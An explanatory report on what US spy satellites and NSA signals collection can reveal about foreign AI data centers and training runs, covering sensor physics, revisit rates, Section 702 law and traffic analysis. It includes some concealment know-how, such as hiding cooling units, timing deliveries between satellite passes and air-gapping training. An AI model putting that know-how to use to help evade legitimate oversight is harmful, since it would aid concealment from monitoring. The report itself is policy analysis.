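# What the National Reconnaissance Office and the NSA can see of AI training and AI developers

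## The two agencies, and what there is to watch in a training run

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) and the National Security Agency (NSA) are two of the 18 organizations in the United States Intelligence Community. The NRO builds and operates the country's spy satellites, and the NSA intercepts foreign communications and other electronic signals. During the Cold War, both agencies monitored targets such as missile fields, radars and weapons plants. Data centers are a newer kind of target. They are buildings full of computers where companies and governments make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and it is not obvious how well the old methods work on them.

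A government might want to know what a rival is building, or to check that the rival is keeping an agreement. Arms control negotiators use the term "national technical means" for the satellites and sensors a state uses to make such checks itself, and several researchers have proposed the same approach for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six rely on satellites to find hidden computing capacity, and only two rely on signals intelligence or cyber operations.

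### Who collects and who interprets

A third organization, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), interprets the NRO's pictures. The legal basis for this division of work is Executive Order 12333, which the Senate Intelligence Committee publishes with amendments up to 2008. The order makes the NRO's director responsible for the research, purchase, launch and operation of "overhead systems" and their data processing facilities. The verbs "analyze" and "produce" appear in the order's paragraphs on the NSA, for signals, and on the NGA, for geospatial intelligence, but not in its paragraph on the NRO.

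The NRO likewise writes in *Enabling the mission* that its partners in the Intelligence Community analyze and interpret the data and imagery. Before he became NRO director, Roger Mason described the mission as "obtaining and providing the information used to create intelligence" in his written answers to senators, in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Questions for Dr. Roger Mason*. He took office on August 17, 2026, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Povak*.

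Suppose a White House official wants to know whether a rival state has finished a certain data center. The request goes through NGA, which manages the government's imagery requirements. NRO operators point a satellite at the site (intelligence officers call this tasking), and NRO ground stations turn the raw sensor readings into a usable image. An NGA analyst compares it with earlier images and reports that the roofs are on and one substation is complete, but there is no cooling equipment yet. If the official instead wants to know what the site's managers are telling each other, the request goes to the NSA, which processes and reports signals from NRO satellites and its other sources.

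The NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* explains that the agency collects only in response to formal requirements from offices with an official need. So on either route, someone has to request the intelligence. A satellite may well photograph a data center that no customer has asked about, but the picture may then sit in an archive unstudied.

In practice the line between collecting and interpreting is a little blurred. Chris Scolese, Mason's predecessor, told a conference in May 2026 that NRO software already detects objects "across hundreds of classes" inside the analysts' tools. *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities* (Scolese, 2026) does not list the classes, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include industrial chillers or transformers. An NRO algorithm may label an object before an NGA analyst opens the image, but the analyst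 still has to judge what a group of such objects indicates.

The NRO and NGA divide commercial imagery in a similar way. The NRO buys the images, and NGA buys algorithms and data services that extract information from them. *NRO, NGA & Space Force ISR Turf War Explained* (Collins, 2026) described a dispute over this division that also involved the Space Force.

### Three kinds of intelligence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, recognizes six sources of intelligence. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* gives the official definitions. Three of the six sources matter most here.

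Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, such as radar signals. At a data center, it might come from a message in which the construction manager asks a supplier when the next shipment of chips will arrive.

Imagery intelligence comes from optical, infrared or radar pictures of the ground. For a data center, an example is a photograph of long rows of cooling units beside a windowless hall. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other large buildings.

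Measurement and signature intelligence comes from physical traces that a target cannot avoid giving off, such as heat, vibration or chemical emissions. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) rates infrared sensing as particularly promising for concealed sites because that heat is hard to mask. Using an infrared image to find a warm building is imagery work, but calculating from it how many megawatts of heat the building gives off is measurement and signature work. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency manages this third discipline, rather than the NSA or NGA.

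NRO hardware can contribute to all three. *Above and Beyond*, an NRO leaflet for the public, explains that some of the agency's satellites take high-resolution images, some detect signals such as radio waves, and some use infrared and other sensors.

### The physical side of a training run

An AI model is stored on a computer as a very large set of numbers. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers, and a training run is one such computation from start to finish. The chips process a body of data, compare the model's output with it, and adjust the numbers slightly, over and over. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users. Training and inference can use the same chips in the same building.

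Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Analysts usually compare AI chips with Nvidia's H100, which is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. Google, Amazon and others run chips of their own design, which analysts convert into H100-equivalents. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly three times the amount above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Ten times as many chips at the same efficiency would finish the run in nine days. But developers with more chips have generally trained larger models instead of finishing sooner, so large runs still tend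 to take weeks or months.

As a rule of thumb, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt (kW) each. A single H100 uses up to 0.7 kW, and its share of the power for the server and network accounts for most of the rest. The table compares this rule with estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of large AI data centers. IT power is the electricity the computers use, excluding cooling and losses, and the last column divides it by capacity.

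| Site | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |

At these ratios, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw between 8 and 13 MW. The rule is good enough for rough estimates, but it depends on the type of chip and will become less accurate as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, a 10 MW hall filled with new chips two years from now would have about two and a half times the computing capacity of one filled today.

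A large site has bulky power and cooling equipment, most of it outdoors, on roofs or beside the buildings. High-voltage lines bring power to a substation, where transformers step the voltage down for the halls. Fans, chillers or cooling towers carry the heat away. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to the IT power. For the 96 sites in its database, IT power is 15.1 gigawatts and total facility power is 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Average consumption is lower, typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because machines stand idle or need maintenance.

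### Five questions

The question of whether the agencies can see AI training combines several questions that need different evidence: whether there is a data center at a given place, how large it is, whether it is training a model, who is using it, and how capable the resulting model is.

Finding the building falls mainly to NRO satellites and NGA analysts. Its size helps narrow the search, but many large data centers do ordinary computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW. An analyst who has found a large data center must still work out whether it holds AI chips, and its cooling equipment might reveal this. The NSA can help by intercepting orders for chips or transformers, which may show NGA where to look.

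An analyst can also use imagery to judge size, by counting and measuring the cooling units and transformers and estimating power from them. This gives the site's capacity, the most power it could draw. Figures for actual consumption would come from measurement and signature intelligence, or from the NSA if someone at the site reports them over a channel it can intercept.

It is much harder to tell from above whether the site is training a model. The halls, transformers and fans look the same during training as during inference, and Epoch AI counts a site as an AI data center whether its owner uses it to experiment on models, train them or serve them to customers. Changes in power draw over time might distinguish these activities, but one photograph can't record them, so a sensor would have to monitor the site for hours or days. The NSA could find out more easily in principle, because engineers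 write to each other about their training runs, but it may not be able to read those messages.

Pictures of a data center are close to useless for identifying who uses it. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, but Anthropic uses it, and Oracle runs the Abilene site for OpenAI. A photograph of the Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, which Epoch AI puts at 473 MW, shows buildings operated by DayOne but not whose models run inside them. Contracts, payments and correspondence would identify the user, and these are the kind of material that the NSA or human sources collect. Many of the leading AI developers, however, are corporations chartered in the United States, which legally count as "U.S. persons", so the NSA may collect information about them only under special procedures.

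A model's capability is the hardest thing to judge from satellite images. NGA could in principle use the size of a site and the length of a run to estimate roughly the most FLOP that could have gone into a model. But developers get very different results from the same amount of computation, depending on their data and methods. To learn what a model can do, an agency needs test results, internal reports or the model itself. The NSA might obtain these from a foreign developer's networks. The NRO could contribute only if one of its signals satellites happened to pick up the relevant traffic.

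The NRO's satellites are most useful for finding the building and judging its size, and the NSA is most useful for learning about the user and the model. Recognizing a training run is the task that either agency seems least able to do alone.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No public document shows how well the agencies can answer any of this. Executive Order 12333 requires the head of every intelligence agency to protect its sources, methods and activities from unauthorized disclosure. The NRO keeps its satellites' capabilities and orbits strictly secret, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How NRO, NSA Are Restructuring SIGINT Collection & Processing for Multi-Domain Fusion*. But Scolese claimed in his May 2026 speech that the NRO had opened its architecture and plans to a wider public, "a bit at least".

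The NSA and NGA also keep secret the requirements that set their targets, so outsiders can't infer from official silence about a particular data center whether anyone is watching it.

Outside studies fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's analysts use high-resolution satellite images, building permits and their knowledge of how companies build data centers. An agency that can buy commercial images and has its own satellites should be able to learn at least as much from imagery, so such studies indicate the minimum that the NRO and NGA can jointly learn about an open site.

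Epoch AI's work is a less reliable lower bound on what NGA could learn about a hidden site. Most of the large sites Epoch AI covers are in the United States, where its analysts can often find a permit or a company announcement to compare with the image. A state that conceals a data center publishes neither. NGA's analysts would have better sensors than Epoch AI but far fewer documents, and I doubt anyone without a clearance can say which difference matters more.

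## What official documents show about NRO satellites

On May 6, 2026, Scolese told a conference of geospatial specialists that the NRO had added more than 200 satellites in two years. The Senate Intelligence Committee gave the same total in a question to Mason, but said the launches took place over "the past few years" and described many of the satellites as smaller and less capable. Neither account says how many of the satellites take pictures, so outsiders can't use them to calculate how often an NRO camera passes over a given data center. Some of the agency's satellites, such as the SILENTBARKER satellites it launched with the Space Force in 2023, watch other objects in orbit rather than the ground.

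### A few large satellites and many small ones

For decades the NRO relied on a few large, expensive satellites, which officials call "exquisite". Since May 2024 it has also been launching many small satellites into low orbits. Officials call this fleet the "proliferated architecture". Lyons-Burt (2026), in *Christopher Scolese Exits NRO After Nearly 7-Year Tenure, 5 Wash100 Awards*, traces part of the fleet to a $1.8 billion contract with SpaceX from 2021. The contract is classified, so the figure comes from press reports.

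Mason's written answers give the fullest recent description of how the two fleets divide the work. He told the Intelligence Committee that small satellites can take over much of the routine work, with frequent optical, radar and signals coverage, while the large ones focus on the most demanding targets. He thought some missions would always need large satellites because physics requires a wide aperture or a lot of power. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Roger Mason*, he promised to speed up the move to the mixed fleet.

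Mason's answers are good evidence of where the NRO is heading but weaker evidence of what its satellites can do today. He had left government in 2014 and was working in industry when he wrote them, and he said more than once that he had not yet received the agency's briefings.

He can now act on them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Results of Committee Executive Business Meeting* (2026) records a 17-0 vote in his favor on June 23. His former employer, V2X (2026), announced on August 17, the day he took office, that the full Senate had confirmed him.

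The small satellites also help the fleet survive an attack. Mason described China and Russia as building weapons to blind or destroy American satellites, and a fleet of hundreds is harder to disable than a fleet of ten. Some of the 200 launches therefore added protection as well as coverage.

### The budget and the 2027 authorization bill

The NRO's budget is secret. SpaceNews' *Trump picks industry executive Roger Mason to lead National Reconnaissance Office* describes it only as "believed to be in the tens of billions of dollars annually". A firmer but much older figure is the $10.3 billion the NRO requested for fiscal year 2013, according to a budget document that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked and the *Washington Post* reported on that year.

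The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would also keep the amounts for intelligence activities in a classified schedule. The committee reported the bill to the Senate on May 20, 2026, and two of its provisions directly concern the NRO.

Section 503 would let the NRO's director pay for arrangements with foreign countries for intelligence activities "conducted with and by" the agency. The director could also use money that Congress had not appropriated, under three conditions. The Defense Department could not use it for a purpose Congress had already refused to fund. Proceeds from selling equipment or services could buy only similar replacements. The director could not use this authority to acquire things mainly for the benefit of the United States. The director would have to report the spending to committees in both houses.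 The section describes no particular arrangement, though a ground station on an ally's territory or a jointly run satellite would seem to fit.

Section 403 is narrower. It would add the NRO to a passage of the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 that covers security personnel at certain installations. Neither provision affects what the satellites observe.

### What each sensor could record at a data center

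The NRO does not publish the performance of its sensors, but the physics of each type of sensor is public and is enough to say roughly what each could record at a large data center.

| Sensor | Clear day | Clear night | Under cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Buildings, cooling units, transformers, vehicles | Little except site lighting | Cloud tops |
| Thermal infrared | Warm roofs and equipment, mixed with the sun's heat | Warm roofs and equipment against cooler ground | Cloud tops |
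| Synthetic aperture radar | Shapes of buildings and metal equipment, changes on the ground | The same | The same |
| Signals | Radio links, phones, satellite terminals | The same | The same |

Optical cameras record reflected sunlight. Their images are the easiest to interpret, and they are most useful during construction, because an analyst can see how the halls are laid out before the roof goes on. Afterwards the analyst has to rely on the equipment outside. A state that wants to hide a data center could put the cooling units under a canopy or build the whole site inside an existing factory. Scolese acknowledged that adversaries keep developing "sophisticated means to camouflage their capabilities or actions".

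Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that objects radiate, so they don't need sunlight. Surfaces at everyday temperatures radiate most strongly at wavelengths around 10 micrometers. Images taken at night are more useful, because during the day the sun warms a dark roof whether or not the computers below it are running. A thermal image could show that half the cooling units at a finished site are still cold, which an optical image would not show. Commercial companies already take thermal images of data centers. It is not publicly known whether the NRO's infrared sensors work at the right wavelengths for this.

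Synthetic aperture radar sends out its own microwaves and records the echoes, so darkness and cloud barely affect it. Metal reflects microwaves strongly, so transformers, fences and rows of chillers stand out. An analyst can also compare two passes over the same ground to find places where the surface has changed by as little as a few centimeters. Fresh trenches for power cables might show up this way even after builders have filled them in. But radar does not measure heat, so it can't distinguish a running data hall from an empty one.

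Signals satellites can intercept little from a finished data center, because nearly all its traffic travels through optical fiber, which leaks practically no signal into space. They could intercept more during construction, when hundreds of workers use phones and two-way radios and a remote site may depend on a satellite terminal until fiber is installed.

Each sensor covers some of the others' weaknesses. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes software that combines optical, radar and infrared images with text reports and data about signals, so that analysts can keep following a site when one source fails. If a data center were under cloud for a month in winter, analysts could follow its construction by radar and wait for a clear night to measure its heat.

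### How small a detail a satellite can show

A telescope can't show arbitrarily small details, even with perfect optics. Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening, and the spreading blurs together points that lie close to each other. It gets worse at longer wavelengths and better with a wider mirror. For a satellite looking straight down, the limit is:

smallest detail = 1.22 × wavelength × altitude / mirror width

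Outsiders usually assume that the NRO's largest optical satellites have a mirror 2.4 meters wide, though the agency has never confirmed this. They base the assumption partly on the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror has that width, and partly on two unused telescopes of the same size that the NRO gave NASA in 2012.

With a 2.4-meter mirror at an altitude of 300 km, visible light at 0.5 micrometers gives:

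1.22 × 0.0000005 m × 300,000 m / 2.4 m = 0.076 m

The mirror's best possible resolution in visible light, at a wavelength of 0.5 micrometers, is about 8 cm. Heat radiation at 10 micrometers has a wavelength 20 times as long, so the same mirror could resolve details no finer than about 1.5 meters.

The formula works reasonably well for WorldView-3, a commercial satellite whose design is public. The satellite has a 1.1-meter mirror and flies at 617 km. The formula gives a resolution of 34 cm, and the operator advertises 31 cm.

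The assumed mirror size can also be checked against one public picture from the NRO's own fleet. In August 2019 a rocket exploded on its launch pad at Iran's Semnan space center, and the next day President Trump posted a photograph of the damage on Twitter. Amateur satellite trackers worked out from the shadows and the viewing angle that it came from USA 224, a large optical satellite launched in 2011. Analysts estimated that the picture showed details of about 10 cm or smaller. The satellite had viewed the pad at a slant, from farther away than its altitude. At a distance of 400 km the formula gives 10 cm for a 2.4-meter mirror, which is consistent with the analysts' estimate. This doesn't prove the mirror is that size, because the posted image may have been a reduced copy of the original.

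A resolution of 10 cm is enough to count most of what would interest an analyst outdoors at a data center. The fans on a typical rooftop chiller are roughly a meter across, so each would span about ten resolvable details. An analyst could count the fans, identify the chiller model from its shape, and look up how much heat it can remove, which would give the capacity of the cooling plant. At 1.5 meters in the thermal band, the fans would blur together, but a chiller several meters long would still stand out as a warm or cold block, which would indicate whether it was running.

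These figures are best cases, because haze, vibration and the detector all blur the image further. The limits also grow with distance, doubling to 15 cm and 3 meters at 600 km.

The small satellites presumably take less detailed images. The NRO has not published their mirror sizes, but a half-meter mirror at 300 km, for example, would give a resolution of 37 cm in visible light and a little over 7 meters in the thermal band. At 7 meters, an analyst could see that a large roof was warm but could hardly separate one chiller from the next. Because of the physics Mason referred to, the NRO will probably have to use its few large satellites to get detailed heat images of data centers, however many small ones it launches.

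By the same formula, a radar with a wavelength of 3 cm and an antenna 2.4 meters wide could not distinguish objects less than about 4.6 km apart from an altitude of 300 km. Synthetic aperture radar gets around this limit by recording echoes all along the satellite's path and combining them by computer, as if they had come from a single antenna several kilometers long. Commercial operators sell radar images that show details of about 25 cm, taken by satellites small enough for a proliferated fleet.

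### Buying pictures from companies

In May 2022 the NRO announced contracts with three American companies, Maxar, BlackSky and Planet, for optical images over up to ten years. Earlier that year it had signed agreements on radar data with Airbus U.S., Capella Space, ICEYE U.S., PredaSAR and Umbra. In September 2022 it added six companies that detect and locate radio transmitters from orbit, including HawkEye 360 and Spire Global. The radar and radio agreements began as trials, in which the NRO examined the data's quality before deciding whether to buy more.

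Scolese said in his May 2026 speech that the agency had since set up an office to bring commercial capabilities into its system. Mason told the Senate Intelligence Committee that commercial companies could not meet every intelligence need but were often cheap and capable enough. He is hardly neutral, having sat on the boards of Maxar and Capella.

Commercial images show less detail than the Semnan photograph, but a government can share them freely and, as Mason pointed out, pass them to allies at once. This would help if the United States ever accused another country of concealing a data center, because it could publish a commercial picture of the site without revealing its own satellites' abilities the way Trump's 2019 post did.

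The same openness also helps foreign governments that want to hide a site. Mason noted that foreign governments provide much of the revenue these companies earn from outside the United States government. An official planning a hidden site could therefore buy pictures of it and check how visible it is before the Americans look.

### What more satellites change

A larger fleet mainly shortens the time between views of the same place. A satellite at 300 km circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, while the Earth turns by about 2,500 km at the equator, so each orbit passes over a different strip of ground. If a satellite can image 500 km to either side of its path, it covers a strip 1,000 km wide each time it crosses the equator. It crosses 32 times a day, so its strips cover about 32,000 km of the equator's 40,000 km. A data center on the equator would come into view about 0.8 times a day, for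 a minute or two each time. Thirty such satellites, well spaced, would provide about one view per hour.

The public record doesn't contain the numbers needed to repeat this calculation for the real fleet. Scolese claimed "shorter revisit times" but gave no figures. Many of the looks in the example would also be at a steep slant, from almost 600 km away, and about half of them would be at night.

A large data center takes many months to build, so one clear picture every few weeks is enough to follow the work. The old fleet could manage that if someone asked for the pictures. Frequent pictures are more useful for catching brief events, such as a convoy of trucks delivering servers. When there were only a few imaging satellites, a careful site manager could look up their orbits, which hobbyists publish, and schedule deliveries for the gaps. This is much harder with satellites overhead every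 hour, and Scolese listed the difficulty of hiding activity among the benefits of the new fleet.

Frequent imaging could also help an analyst recognize a training run, since a series of thermal images over a day might show whether a site's heat output stays level or rises and falls. But hourly images would miss changes that last only minutes, and the small satellites may not carry thermal sensors. Mason named only optical, radar and signals when he listed the kinds of coverage they could provide.

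Adding satellites does not make it possible to see through a roof, because sheet metal and concrete block visible light, heat radiation and the microwaves that imaging radars use. A thousand pictures of a closed hall show no more about the type of chip inside than ten do, unless something outside the hall changes.

The agencies also don't claim to watch everywhere at once. According to SpaceNews, Brett Markham, NGA's deputy director, said in a speech on May 3, 2026, that some people wanted to know everything all the time and believed the government already could. He added, "I wish that were true." He was speaking to suppliers and military customers, so he had little reason to understate what his agency can do, but he gave no figure for how far short it falls.

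### Competition for satellites and analysts

A bigger fleet also brings more customers. Markham said in the same speech that demand for geospatial intelligence had risen sharply over the past year, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). Mason called the demand "insatiable".

Data centers seem to be at a disadvantage in this competition. The Senate Armed Services Committee pressed Mason on "constant monitoring and tracking of critical mobile targets", and he replied that small satellites would provide it. Missile launchers and ships may be gone by the next pass, so a collection manager who is short of capacity can observe them first and a data center a day later. Such a delay would do little harm to monitoring construction, but it could ruin a plan to measure a site's heat every hour for a week.

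Someone then has to examine the pictures, but William Adkins, the NRO's principal deputy director, told a conference that "we don't have enough humans to go through all this", according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. Object-detection software solves only part of this problem because it is worse at judging context than at finding objects, according to SpaceNews. A program can find 60 chillers beside a large building, but an analyst may still need to know who ordered them and what the local power company has been building.

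The agencies try to save effort through "tipping and cueing", in which a detection by one satellite automatically directs another to the same place. A signals satellite might detect new radio traffic in an empty valley and prompt an optical satellite to photograph it on the next pass. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that this practice had grown by "orders of magnitude" in recent years. Scolese gave an older example of combining sensors. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRO's Red Dot program combined signals with satellite images to locate probable roadside bombs, and warned troops in near real time. A similar program for data centers is conceivable, but its designers would first have to decide which signals and shapes distinguish an AI site from a warehouse or an ordinary data center. Its results would also be harder to confirm than Red Dot's, which troops could check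 because they kept finding bombs.

### Whether the NRO is looking at AI data centers

Neither Scolese's speech nor Mason's answers to the Intelligence Committee shows anyone directing NRO satellites to collect intelligence on AI data centers. Scolese cited China's spending on AI as a reason for the NRO to innovate faster. The data centers Mason mentioned run the government's own cloud computing.

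This is weak evidence that no such tasking exists. The speech was public, the answers were unclassified, and neither man would have named a current target in them. The US government treats AI as a contest with China, so China's largest AI sites are an obvious intelligence subject, and NGA has probably requested a picture of at least one. But that is an inference from motive, and it doesn't show how often the satellites collect images of these sites or how closely analysts study them.

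The NRO leaves analysis to its partners, so its files may be a poor place to look for proof. Mason confirmed to the Senate Intelligence Committee that the NRO keeps raw data only until it has passed them to NGA and the NSA, typically within 45 days. Any request for pictures of a Chinese data center, and any report on what they showed, would more likely be in those two agencies' records.

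## What official documents and leaks show about NSA collection

The NSA is as secretive as the NRO, but far more of its records have leaked. In 2013 Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of internal NSA documents, and newspapers published many of them over the next few years. These documents describe particular operations, which official publications almost never do. But nearly all of them date from 2013 or earlier, when hardly anyone trained large AI models, so they can't show whether the agency follows AI developers today. The more recent evidence is mostly laws, court rulings and official statistics, which reveal more about the NSA's legal powers than about its actual operations.

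### Four ways of collecting signals

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, authorizes most of the NSA's work abroad. It lets the agency collect foreigners' communications outside the United States without court approval. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, covers collection inside the United States. It requires American companies to help the government obtain the communications of foreigners who are abroad.

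Radio interception is the oldest method and falls mainly under the executive order. The NSA uses antennas on the ground, on ships and on aircraft, as well as the NRO's signals satellites. One specialized group of these satellites, the Naval Ocean Surveillance System, locates ships by the signals they transmit, according to ExecutiveBiz. Such satellites might help track a freighter carrying electrical transformers for a new data center, though AI chips usually travel by air.

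Fiber-optic cables carry nearly all international internet traffic. The NSA taps them abroad under the executive order, often with an allied agency, and inside the United States under Section 702, with the help of telecommunications companies. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, based on the Snowden documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying data from private links between Google's data centers outside the United States, and from similar links at Yahoo. According to an NSA document, this collection produced 181 million new records in 30 days. Google had not yet encrypted these links but sped up its work to do so, so the same tap would probably yield much less readable data today.

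Section 702 also lets the NSA obtain data directly from companies such as Google and Microsoft. An analyst chooses an email address or phone number that a foreign target uses, and the provider must hand over the target's messages. This includes messages on American servers, according to *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the program, found that the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. About 91 percent came from providers and the rest from cables.

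In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that must help with NSA collection. Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a critic of the program, called the range "dizzying" in testimony to Congress. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that the change followed a court case in which the operator of a cloud computing data center successfully argued that the old definition did not cover it. The law therefore probably now covers American companies that rent out computing capacity, at least when a foreign target is their customer.

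The NSA also breaks into foreign computers and networks, again under the executive order. According to budget documents that the *Washington Post* published in 2013, one intrusion program had secretly installed software on 68,975 machines by 2011. The program had a staff of 1,870 but made full use of only 8,448 of those machines. Other leaked documents describe how NSA staff opened packages of network equipment on their way to foreign customers, added hidden implants and sent the packages on.

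### Section 702 after April 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. House leaders failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month extension, and Congress instead passed a ten-day one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). Congress passed a second short extension on April 30, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). On June 11 the House rejected a third, by 198 votes to 218, and the law lapsed the next day.

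Collection has continued anyway. The surveillance court had approved the program for another year in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) says existing orders stay in force until they expire. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the last day as March 17, 2027, based on the Brennan Center's calculation. It also reports 349,823 targets in 2025.

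Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a congressional hearing in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal because internet companies might start refusing to comply, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. A company that refused would have a weak legal case. The Congressional Research Service says that the court can still enforce its directives and hold a company in contempt, and that the court asserted the same power in 2008 after an earlier surveillance law expired.

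Supporters of the program hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, criticized this plan as a way to avoid reforms that the incoming Democratic majority would probably demand. Congress had not settled the matter by November 18.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the March certification runs out. It will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. A Chinese military laboratory would qualify easily. An engineer at a privately owned Chinese AI company is a harder case, because the government would need evidence tying the engineer or the company to the Chinese state. Section 702 required only that the engineer be a foreigner abroad whose messages were likely to contain foreign intelligence.

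The NSA's collection abroad rests on the executive order and needs no renewal. In a lapse, the agency would lose data that American companies hold, such as the engineer's Gmail account. Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley have already urged the administration to look for other ways to cover the affected targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

### What an AI developer sends out

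A developer can't train a large model without communicating with the outside world. Its staff recruit people, buy chips, rent computing capacity and connect to machines in other cities, and the NSA could in principle intercept some of these communications.

| What leaves the developer | Where the NSA might collect it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff messages | Email providers, phones, company servers | Plans, failed runs, test results |
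| Chip purchases | Suppliers' email, bank transfers, shipping records | Number and type of chips, destination |
| Cloud accounts | American cloud companies | Computing capacity rented, stored files |
| Remote logins | Cables, routers | Which office uses which data center |
| Transfers of model files | Cables, storage accounts | That a model exists, or the model itself |

Staff messages would be the most informative, but some are easier to collect than others. Chinese engineers mostly write to each other on Chinese services such as WeChat and Feishu. American law can't compel the operators of these services to help, so the NSA would usually have to break into a server or a phone. When the engineers write to foreign suppliers or co-authors, they may use Gmail or Outlook, which Section 702 covers.

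Chip purchases are hard to keep secret because they are so large. At about $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million and fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Someone has to negotiate the price, arrange payment and book the freight. A buyer who is evading American export controls may add intermediaries in several countries, which hides the buyer's name but creates more messages to intercept. The NSA has also collected payment data. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2013 that an NSA database held 180 million financial records in 2011, some from the SWIFT network that banks use for international transfers.

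A cloud account could answer the question of size more precisely than any satellite image. Suppose a foreign developer rents 2,000 H100s from an American company for 60 days. That is 2.9 million chip-hours, and at 40 percent of the rated speed it comes to:

2,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds = about 4 × 10^24 FLOP

If the provider emailed the bill to the customer, the NSA could obtain that email. It is less clear whether the agency could demand the provider's own usage records. A developer with something to hide would be unlikely to use an American provider.

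Remote logins are mostly useful for linking a site to the people who use it. An NGA analyst may have found a new data center without knowing whose it is. If the NSA sees machines there exchanging traffic every working day with a company's office in Beijing, that company is the likely user, even if nobody can read the traffic.

A finished model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second transfers in about 27 minutes. Anyone who intercepted an unencrypted copy would have the model and could test what it can do. Developers such as DeepSeek publish the files of many Chinese models for anyone to download, so interception would give the NSA an advantage only with models that a developer has not released.

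### What stays inside, and what traffic patterns show

The training computation itself produces almost no outside traffic. If each of 10,000 chips has a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, the connections inside the building have a combined capacity of 4 million gigabits per second. That is 40,000 times the capacity of a 100-gigabit line to the outside. The chips exchange their results over the internal network, and an eavesdropper on the outside line receives none of it. (A run split between several data centers is an exception, because the sites have to exchange results too.)

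An operator could even disconnect its computers from outside networks. Fifteen trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, so a courier could bring the training text on three large hard disks and take the finished model away on one. Engineers would then have to work on site. However, the *New York Times* reported in January 2014 that the NSA used tiny radio transmitters, hidden in USB plugs or circuit boards, to reach computers with no internet connection. In most cases, a spy, a manufacturer or an unwitting user had to insert the hardware.

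Encryption protects much of the traffic that does leave. When only the sender and recipient hold the keys, the company that carries the messages can't read them or hand over readable copies. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* describes a criminal case in which the messaging service Signal answered a subpoena with the date an account was created and the date it last connected. The NSA spent about $250 million a year on getting around encryption, according to documents that newspapers published in 2013. Snowden thought that strong encryption worked, and that the agency usually got past it by attacking the computers at either end, where the text is readable.

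Encrypted traffic still reveals the addresses of the two computers, when they communicate, and how much data moves in each direction. An analyst might use these details to distinguish inference from training, which is the hardest thing to determine from satellite images. A data center that serves users receives many small requests from many places, more by day than by night. One used only for training has few outside contacts and occasionally sends or receives large files.

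The method has weaknesses. Many sites both train models and serve users, and some models now search the web or use outside software during training, which creates traffic like a user's. A company can also receive users' requests in one city and send them over a private line to a distant data center, so an eavesdropper on the public internet would see traffic only at the first city.

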